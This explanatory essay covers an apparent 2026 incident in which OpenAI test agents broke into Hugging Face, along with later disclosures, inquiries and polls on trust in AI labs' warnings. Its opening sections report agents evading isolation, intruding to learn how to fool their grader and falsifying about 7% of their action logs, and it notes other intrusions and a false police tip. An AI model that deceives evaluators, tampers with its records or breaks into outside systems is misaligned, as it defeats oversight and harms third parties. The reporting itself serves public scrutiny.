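METR and Redwood Research published their own account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on August 26. According to the paper, the three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI had planned on two days but invited them back twice after they pointed out problems with the data. They took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 complete records of agents' actions and reasoning.

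OpenAI limited the review to June 26 through July 13, which excluded the warning signs in May and the discovery in late July. The review also did not cover the quality of OpenAI's own investigation or its plans for repairs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it allowed at most thirty word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning. The researchers said that, except where they noted it, nothing important to their conclusions was missing. They also disclosed that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stood by their findings.

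About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had said in July that the models were trying to steal the test's answers, but the review found that the agents had worked out how to produce those answers within hours of setting up the board, days before the attack. They believed that the grader would also check how they had got each answer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

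This motive is more worrying than the one in OpenAI's first account, because the agents were not only taking a shortcut by stealing answers but also studying how to deceive their evaluators. They researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, which investigators depend on to reconstruct an incident. About 7% of the records the reviewers examined contained small falsifications.

OpenAI moved closer to this explanation in its August post. It still called looking up solutions online "a primary driver", but acknowledged that many agents kept attacking after they had the correct answer. The two accounts therefore nearly agree on why the agents attacked. The review can't be used to confirm anything else in OpenAI's report, because the researchers did not see that report before publication or check its claims.

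It also leaves open what Calvin, quoted by Mission Local, called the question of "what OpenAI knew and when". OpenAI answered part of that question by publishing the dates of the early alerts. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents. Hugging Face's July 29 account of the attack included code and evidence from its systems, whereas OpenAI's was almost entirely prose.

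According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR later asked for broader terms. The group wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers would be able to run the models and analyse their training data. By then, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers had acted against users' intentions, broken out of tests or faked results.

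### The September reports

KQED warned in July that silence from Google, Meta and others didn't mean they had nothing to report. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, and Meta disclosed a similar case on August 5. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists these cases and several that came out later. The table adds the RubyGems case, which Willison (2026) covered.

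| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, which distributes code | May | September | Outside researchers |
| Google's Gemini broke into three companies | May | September 18 | Google, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked |
| An OpenAI agent got into an Australian health statistics portal | June 18 | September 24 | Australia's prime minister |
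| Anthropic's Claude sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder | July 18 | October 9 | Anthropic |

These dates weaken the case for calling the incident "unprecedented". Three of the four cases happened before the attack on Hugging Face, and two of those three involved OpenAI's own agents, though OpenAI may not have known about those two cases in July. The company's August report claimed more narrowly that this was the first known case of a *group* of agents attacking without authorisation. Sam Altman still called it the most severe incident the company had seen.

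Google said it had not disclosed its three intrusions because the model did no harm and stopped once it identified a target as real. By that standard, the public would hear only about intrusions that caused harm or continued after that point. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, thought OpenAI took too long to disclose the breach of the health portal, although no personal information was involved.

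The cases are also not fully independent, and several labs may have been reporting the results of the same mistake. Irregular, a security startup, ran the tests in which Google's and Meta's models escaped, and it linked the Meta case to a test-environment fault that Anthropic had already disclosed.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on September 26 that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating "tens of thousands" of incidents. The number came from unnamed sources and covers everything from attempts to dodge monitoring to real break-ins, including incidents in tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many runs the companies examined. A lab that ran a million tests and saw problems in 1% of them would have 10,000 incidents. Anthropic did give a total in July, when it disclosed three break-ins in a review of more than 141,000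 runs, or about one in 47,000.

OpenAI announced the same day that it was pausing training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Two days later it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' safety concerns.

### Inquiries, and a reporting law that did not apply

No law required OpenAI to tell the public about the attack. An official from the California governor's emergency office told legislators on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report to the state under SB 53. The law does not cover most of what happens during a safety evaluation, which is when these models escaped. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his stricter earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. OpenAI had opposed that bill. It now asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The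 Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revive parts of the vetoed bill (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Two months later, his office announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight." The link between an incident and a policy is unusually clear here, although the order followed the whole series of disclosures, not only OpenAI's.

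Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August to find out whether its safety controls had violated consumer protection law, according to *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* (Kanchwala). California's attorney general also opened an investigation. Republican senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions with a deadline of October 1. He called it reckless to have continued testing after staff detected the behaviour, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026). His criticism relies on facts that OpenAI left out of its July disclosure and published in August.

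On November 2, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware's Department of Justice had followed with its own subpoena. A year earlier, the department had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company.

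## How the public reads company warnings: polls and experiments

After the Hugging Face attack, senators and state prosecutors could demand answers from OpenAI, but most people can only decide how far to believe what a company publishes. Over the past year, pollsters have often asked Americans about AI companies and AI risks but rarely about a particular warning, and the answers depend heavily on the wording of the questions.

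### Suspicion of the companies' proposals

On June 18 and 19, 2026, about a week into the export ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 US adults for its own research. It asked which statement best described the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their industry. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 43% thought the proposals were designed primarily to benefit the companies and 9% primarily to protect the public. 15% thought they were designed equally for both purposes, and 33% were unsure or felt they had too little information.

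In the same poll, 89% supported making companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. Just as many wanted independent reviews before release, and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system. These figures probably overstate how many people have firm views. The percentages for the four answers on publishing test results, from strong support to strong opposition, add up to 100%, so respondents apparently could not say they were unsure.

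Verasight did offer that option when it asked whom people trusted more to determine whether "the model" was safe, apparently a reference to the dispute behind the ban. Of all respondents, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, 30% chose the US government, and 14% chose Anthropic.

People can distrust a company's proposed rules and still believe the danger it describes is real. For example, a person can think Anthropic's models are dangerous and also that Anthropic's preferred law would mostly hurt its competitors.

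Public First asked more directly about warnings in an online poll of 2,064 US adults for *Politico* on September 13–15, 2026. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had recently called for slower AI development. About half of respondents said that AI leaders who warn the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Another 26% said such statements were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. The question was about extinction, and people might answer differently about a specific claim, such as OpenAI's finding that Astra could break into hardened systems. Respondents who think the executives are sincere may also still think they are wrong.

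Many Americans both distrust AI companies and worry about the dangers of AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on September 30, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The two shares add to 147%, so at least 47% of respondents must have given both answers.

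### How much people trust AI companies

Anthropic commissioned the largest survey on trust in AI companies, for which YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Anthropic (2026) reported that 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The figure was 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Anthropic has proposed mandatory independent testing, so the result for experts supports its position, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate distrust of companies like itself.

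The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults from September and October. University researchers were among the sources respondents trusted most for guidance on AI safety, and one in five respondents trusted nobody. However, the 15% who knew least about what AI can do trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted university researchers.

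Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), from a survey series with Bentley University, found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Trust fell more among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%. The question covers any business that uses AI, including banks and shops, so it is a poor measure of trust in the labs.

### Whether Americans like AI

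Polls on overall views of AI can produce opposite results. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, conducted between February 27 and March 3, 2026, found far more negative than positive views (Fortune, 2026). A July HarrisX poll of 2,011 registered voters found the reverse, according to *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* in the *New York Post* (Barrab, 2026).

| Poll | What it measured | Negative | Positive | Neither |
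|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2026 | Whether AI does more harm or more good | 39% | 9% | 52% |
| NBC News, February–March 2026 | Overall view of AI | 46% | 26% | 28% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives | 53% | 34% | 13% |
| HarrisX, July 2026 | Overall view of AI | 36% | 56% | 8% |

Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and most of them did. Such differences in answer options explain only part of the gap between NBC and HarrisX. Even if everyone in NBC's middle group had chosen the positive side, the result would have been 54% to 46%, still less favourable than HarrisX's 56% to 36%. The pollsters' samples or the questions they asked earlier in the interview may explain the rest.

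Americans agree more about the pace of development. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC published on October 8, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

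People may believe a warning without treating it as urgent. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026, and 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. But Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. The headline is harsh, because a voter who cares about AI may still put rent and medical bills first.

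People also tend to expect AI to harm others more than themselves. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults in which 49% rated AI as very or extremely risky for society, but only 24% did so for themselves. The University of Wisconsin–Madison and several foundations funded the survey.

### Experiments with the message

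A poll can't separate the effect of a warning from the effect of everything else people have heard about AI. Researchers can come closer by giving people something to read and measuring how their views change, ideally compared with a group that read something else.

Between January and May 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues had 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic AI risks (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). One passage suggested that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, the readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and were less confident that testing can make AI systems safe.

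The researchers reported these changes as Bayes factors, which compare how well two explanations predict the data. The answers about society were around 147,000 times as likely if views had changed as if they had not, and the answers about testing were 37 times as likely. These numbers measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change. Working backwards from the Bayes factors under standard assumptions gives moderate average shifts of very roughly 0.6 and 0.4 standard deviations.

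The drop in confidence in testing matters for labs because a lab that announces a danger usually also asks readers to trust its tests. But this result is less certain than the other one. The researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, which could explain some of the drop. They also had no comparison group that read something harmless.

Another 718 people in the same study read neutral articles that described AI in either human-like terms ("how they think and make the decisions they do") or mechanical ones. The wording made little or no difference to their views. This suggests that a headline's facts matter more than its wording, although the researchers did not test words as strong as "rogue" or "blackmail".

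*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found a larger change in a much less typical group, 89 people who attended a Harvard event in March about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 20% lowered them. The audience had chosen to come and there was no comparison group, so the result is weak evidence of how a news story affects an ordinary reader.

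Warnings about jobs had less effect in a study by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, described in ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*. In March 2024 they gave 2,440 US adults a forecast that human-level AI would arrive by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or no forecast. People who read a forecast expected automation slightly sooner, but their support for measures such as retraining barely changed. The 2060 forecast made people worry more about losing jobs in the next decade than the 2026 forecast did. Menon and Zhang suspected that people found the nearer date harder to believe. If so, a lab that announces an imminent danger may persuade fewer people than one that makes a milder claim, even if the stronger claim is true.

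Critics of extinction warnings often say the warnings distract people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Concern about present harms stayed high even after people read dramatic warnings.

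People also trust AI less than other technology when nobody mentions danger. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) gave 744 Americans news excerpts about AI advances in language, medicine and dating, and gave 747 others news about advances in the same fields that did not involve AI. People trusted the AI advances much less. Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements*, an article on the study, does not give the size of the gap, but it reports that people's emotions, their understanding and how useful they thought the advance was for society explained 90% of the gap in medicine, 64% in dating and 46% in language. Fear was the largest factor only in language, where the AI article was about ChatGPT. A lab's announcement would therefore probably meet some distrust even if it left out the danger.

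### Does it matter who gives the warning?

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious used dial tests to try out different messengers. In separate focus groups, liberal and conservative men and women turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they heard it. The late July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, according to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

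For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives' forecasts with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had not heard of. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and writes that people no longer saw the future dangers as implausible fearmongering. This comparison is weak evidence that an incident with a named victim is more convincing than an executive's forecast, though that may well be true. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the rounds, including adding a passage that acknowledged how much AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it published no group sizes or scores. The firm was looking for messages that would build support for regulation. In the first round, participants had supported the specific rules it proposed whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

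Slingshot Strategies, a polling firm, quoted executives directly in a survey of 1,087 adults, who recorded spoken answers to open questions between March 23 and April 3, 2026. One question quoted Musk's statement that AI is more dangerous than nuclear warheads "by a lot" and asked whether people trusted him to manage the risk. Most did not, and several pointed out unprompted that he was building the technology he warned about. But Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) also notes that many respondents took the warning itself seriously. Because everyone heard it attributed to Musk, the survey can't show whether they would have taken it more seriously from a scientist.

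One experiment comes closest to answering that question. In April, Meijuan Zhang showed 635 Chinese adults a mock social media post about an AI risk (*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026). Each person saw the post attributed at random to one of six sources, including an AI company, scientists, the government and traditional media. Zhang released the raw data and a description of the design in June, but not the results. With about 106 people per source, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences, of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. None of the six sources was a company employee or a government laboratory that had tested the model.

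Almost all of this research uses general articles, invented posts or executives' remarks instead of real lab announcements. None of the studies recruited officials or journalists, who usually read the announcements first, and most of what is known about officials' reactions comes from accounts of the Mythos dispute. The experiment suggested for legislators' staff, with the source assigned at random, would also work with the public. It could use a real statement, such as OpenAI's August warning about Astra, and include a former employee among the sources. Asking participants what they think the model can do would also show who noticed the words "cannot rule out". Reliably detecting a difference of five percentage points between two sources would take about 1,600 people per source, or roughly 6,400 for four sources, which is about an eighth of the number in Anthropic's survey.

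### Did the warnings make AI unpopular?

Some people in politics and the industry blame executives for the public's dislike of AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said in March 2026 that executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public". Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* quoted him and reported that several AI chief executives privately feared a movement to ban AI. The article was mostly about warnings of job losses and social disruption, such as Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate large numbers of office jobs.

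Amodei rejected the explanation in August, in a statement that Willison (2026) quoted. He agreed that AI was unpopular but mainly blamed a decades-old "crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry. He thought an upbeat marketing campaign would not help because people no longer believe promises that AI will cure cancer, and "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer". Amodei has an interest in this answer because he is one of the executives whom critics blame, but polls can partly test its predictions.

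The timing suggests that warnings do not simply drive opinion. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a widely reported statement about the risk of extinction. Gallup found that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good that year, but only 31% did in 2025, even though labs had kept issuing warnings. The share rose to 39% in 2026. That could be a response to new warnings, but it could also reflect concern about jobs, as the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% to 79%.

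Opinion of AI had also been growing more negative on subjects that have little to do with dangerous capabilities. The share of adults who thought AI would do more harm than good in education rose from 54% in April 2025 to 64% in March 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Over the next six months the public heard about Mythos, the export ban, the Hugging Face attack and the executives' calls to slow down, yet the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had changed little by late September. A large effect of announcements about dangerous capabilities on overall opinion would probably have shown up in that period, unless good news about AI offset it.

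Fears about jobs are a harder case for Amodei. Anthropic found that job loss was Americans' most common fear about AI, at 64%, and that people mentioned criminal use and surveillance more often than AI "going rogue". That suggests warnings about weapons and loss of control are not the main reason for AI's unpopularity. But executives, including Amodei, have also warned about jobs. When Slingshot Strategies read people an executive's forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, 48% responded with fear or firm opposition. The poll had no comparison group, so we can't know how many already felt that way. Menon and Zhang's experiment suggests such forecasts change few minds.

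International differences fit Amodei's explanation better. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that people in Southeast Asian countries are the most optimistic about AI and trust their governments most to regulate it, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. But these countries differ in many other ways, including how much their newspapers cover what American executives say.

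The warnings probably aren't the main cause of AI's unpopularity, though they may have contributed. The polls can't establish that distrust is the main cause either, because they mostly survey different people each time. A pollster who recorded people's trust in companies and government before 2023 could survey the same people again to see who has since turned against AI. If Amodei is right, those who already distrusted institutions should have turned against AI most, whether or not they had heard the warnings.

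## Whether the warnings are marketing

About a quarter of Americans told pollsters in September 2026 that executives who talk about extinction are doing marketing, and many columnists, researchers and officials agree. Critics make two accusations: that frightening claims attract customers and investors, and that they persuade governments to write rules that favour the largest companies (regulatory capture). But if the warnings have helped make AI unpopular, they are an odd way to advertise it.

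People often confuse marketing with regulatory capture. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable ‘Weapons We Can’t Even Envision’* (Small, 2026) reported that David Sacks had accused the company of "regulatory capture", and explained the term as using safety warnings for marketing. But a company can advertise through fear without wanting a new law, and a law that holds back its competitors may not improve its image.

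### Fear as a sales pitch

When a lab announces that its model can take over a hardened operating system, it also tells readers that the model is an excellent programmer. An ordinary advertisement for the model's programming skill would get less attention and more scepticism, because readers expect companies to boast about their products but not to call them dangerous.

Two days after the Mythos announcement, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote, "Fear, it turns out, is the ultimate sales pitch." Her column, *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype* (Olson, 2026), was mostly about jobs, which executives had begun discussing after years of talking about extinction. The claim that warnings are marketing is most convincing when they concern jobs, because a forecast that AI will do the work of half a firm's junior staff frightens the staff but also offers their managers a saving.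 Warnings about extinction offer customers no such benefit, so they can help sales only by making the technology seem powerful.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) suggests that system cards may be "the best advertising money can't buy". Its example is a much-repeated story from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which left out the prompts and the human help and so made the model look more independent than it was. The complaint applies less to some later cards. Anthropic's account of the blackmail test included the instructions and the model's lack of alternatives, and the omissions were mostly in the headlines.

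Critics of technology can add to a company's advertising when they accept its exaggerated claims and merely turn the promise into a threat. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" to criticize this in a 2021 essay, which Belshaw discusses in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies the idea to AI. An editor who shortens a lab's "cannot rule out" to "can" makes the same mistake, whatever the lab intended.

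The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accuses the labs of deliberately using warnings as marketing. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, he summed up the company's method in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* as "Scare, hype, release" and wrote that it had "played the media like a fiddle". He pointed out that some of the people behind the GPT-2 announcement now run Anthropic, and that the company's valuation jumped after the Mythos warning.

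That sequence fits a publicity stunt and an honest precaution equally well, since a company that withholds a model until it has safeguards will also warn first and release later. The valuation is also weak evidence, because investors may have been responding to the fear, to Anthropic's growing sales, or to the model's skill at building exploits, which later tests confirmed.

### Fear as a lobbying tool

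In October 2025, Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X to a post by Anthropic's Jack Clark and accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called it "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups. The LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic, and Dario Amodei rejected the charge (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called Sacks's claim "a convenient line" for people who want AI to develop as fast as possible.

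Regulation can work the way Sacks describes. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to spend $20 million a year on testing. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but a startup with revenue of $30 million would probably have to close or sell itself to a larger company.

The laws states have passed don't fit this pattern well. California's SB 53 puts its heavier duties on the largest developers, so it burdens Anthropic and spares most startups. Amodei's later proposals for federal law also focus on frontier companies. A small company could still suffer if legislators lowered the thresholds or it grew large enough to cross them.

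A stronger version of the accusation concerns competition among the leading companies. In September 2026, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. An industry-wide slowdown would keep the leader in front. Karpf was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern was genuine, and agreed that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but he objected to letting the industry police itself.

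But Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the proposal, and neither would gain from keeping Anthropic in the lead. Their support counts against the idea that the plan served only Anthropic, though all three might still benefit from rules that discouraged newcomers.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and fought regulation by casting doubt on evidence that smoking was harmful. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies fight regulation by flooding the public debate with risks that may arise in the future. If this tactic is meant to make people forget about present harms, the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that it doesn't work on ordinary readers. Nobody has run a similar test on legislators, who have less time and can pass only a few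 laws.

### The defence

Some of the people giving the warnings started years before they had anything to sell. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, about five years before he co-founded Anthropic. He therefore probably did not invent the concern as marketing, though he could have found a commercial use for it later.

The warnings have also had drawbacks for the companies. Fable 5's safeguards got in the way of paying customers, and Sacks used Anthropic's own language about Mythos to defend the June export ban. The State of AI, a news site, claimed that month in *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026) that the labs' bankers wanted less frightening language before the companies listed on the stock market. If that is right, the bankers thought that fear would put investors off.

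The companies' leaders also express optimism about AI. Mowshowitz (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026) complains that Amodei always begins with AI's great potential and asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Some of the warnings have proved accurate, including Anthropic's warning that Mythos Preview was good at building exploits. It is less clear whether the warnings about biology were accurate.

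Amodei accepts that warnings and safety work can be good for business. He calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract recruits and customers, so competitors have to copy those practices. He writes that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. The strategy relies on this commercial benefit, so evidence that Anthropic profits from its reputation for safety doesn't contradict his account.

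### Sincerity, truth and profit

Critics and defenders often treat three questions as one: whether the company believes its warning, whether the warning is true, and whether the company benefits from giving it. An answer to one doesn't settle the others. A locksmith who warns a town that its locks are easy to pick may believe it, be right, and sell more locks. A dishonest locksmith might give the same warning just to sell locks and happen to be right, and an honest one might be wrong.

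An AI lab is in a more awkward position because it builds the thing it warns about. Critics can reasonably ask why it doesn't stop, but that question is about whether the lab's conduct is justified and doesn't show that the warning is false.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes another difficulty: labs often warn about models the public won't see for weeks or months. The company then knows much more than its audience, so its warning could be very useful, but the audience can't check it. Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can verify it. Cheap talk can still inform people when the speaker and the audience want the same thing, but it is unreliable when the speaker would gain from being believed whether or not the statement is true.

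Suppose a careful reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model has a certain dangerous capability. The lab would issue a warning 90% of the time if the model had the capability. It would also issue one 60% of the time if the model did not, because its staff are cautious or because warnings bring publicity. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 would have the capability, and the lab would warn about 270 of them. It would also warn about 420 of the 700 models without it. Of the 690 warnings, 270 would be about a model that has the capability, so a warning would raise the reader's estimate from 30% to 39%.

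If an independent laboratory tested the same models and reported the capability in 90% of those that have it and 10% of those that don't, it would raise 270 correct alarms and 70 false ones. That means 79% of its alarms would be correct.

| What the reader learns | Chance of this if the model has the capability | Chance of this if it does not | Reader's belief, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
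| The lab warns | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| The lab issues no warning | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| An independent test finds the capability | 90% | 10% | 79% |
| The lab warns and the test finds it | 81% | 6% | 85% |

All of these rates are invented, and the last row assumes that the lab and the testers make their mistakes independently. The lab and the testers are equally good at spotting a dangerous model and differ only in how often they raise a false alarm. A warning from a lab that warns about nearly everything therefore gives readers little information, even if everyone at the lab is honest. The lab's silence is more informative, and in this example it should lower a reader's estimate from 30% to about 10%.

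### Costly signals

A lab can make its statements more believable by sending costly signals, which are statements or actions that expose it to political, reputational or financial harm if it backs down or breaks its word. *Decoding Intentions*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies this idea to AI and describes four kinds of costly signal.

The first is a public promise that ties the company's hands. Such a promise is a strong signal only if breaking it would hurt the company. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its conditional promise to pause training, and it continued to grow quickly, so the next company that makes such a promise will find it harder to convince people.

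Sunk costs are ones the sender accepts at the outset, such as CSET's example of building facilities for testing AI. Delaying a model is similar, because the company can't get the lost time back. Instalment costs fall due later and keep recurring. For example, a company that gives outside evaluators permanent access accepts that they may find something embarrassing in any year. Reducible costs are high at first, but the sender can recover them over time. CSET's example is research on models whose workings people can understand. Because this research may lead to better products as well as safer ones, it is a good investment and therefore a weaker signal.

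A costly signal is evidence only of sincerity. A lab that delays a model for six weeks probably believes the model needs better protection, but it could be mistaken. Someone still has to test the model to find out whether the danger is real.

### Who gained and who paid in autumn 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and announced that he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that both were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon didn't call the companies' safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, and that private companies should not make such decisions alone.

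Coxon's warning is hard to describe as marketing. He had no product to sell, and he gave up a job at one of the world's fastest-growing companies about ten weeks before it went public. How much money he lost depends on what shares he kept. His resignation is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but weaker evidence of how dangerous the technology is, because many colleagues with the same information stayed.

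Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The estimate could make Anthropic's technology sound powerful, but the admission that it has no plan would be strange marketing for a company that sells itself as careful. The 10% figure is a personal estimate that nobody can check against data.

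In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that weekend, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown and warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei wrote that with coordination, companies could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

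That phrase helps to show what Anthropic would give up under the proposal. Suppose one company is three months, or 13 weeks, ahead of its closest competitor. If both stop for six weeks, the leader keeps its 13-week lead, but if it stops alone, the lead shrinks to seven weeks. The leader therefore gives up much less by calling for everyone to slow down than by slowing down alone. A sincere company would also prefer a joint slowdown, because a competitor that carried on could build the dangerous model instead. The call by itself is therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic is sincere.

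In the prospectus it filed in October for its share sale, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The risk section took up 93 of the document's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

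The length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing is weak evidence of how frightened the company is. Companies have to disclose risks to investors, and a long list helps protect them if shareholders sue. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words in Anthropic's section and 15,600 in Meta's. But the second-longest section, at 50,400 words, came from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that is not generally seen as a threat to human survival.

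The filing's tone may be more revealing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that it played down the danger "quite a lot", mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most problems with controlling AI as ordinary ones. If fear attracts investors, Anthropic had good reason to emphasise the danger there. But warning the public in September and then reassuring investors in October also invites doubts about the company's candour.

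Investors were not put off. Anthropic's IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed 17% above their offer price on November 19, their first day of trading, although American share indexes hit seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

The founders gained most visibly. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* that Dario Amodei's fortune rose from just over $14 billion before the listing to $22.7 billion that afternoon. The founders have made a voluntary pledge to give away 80% of their shares. If Amodei does so, and most of his fortune is in shares, he would keep roughly $4.5 billion.

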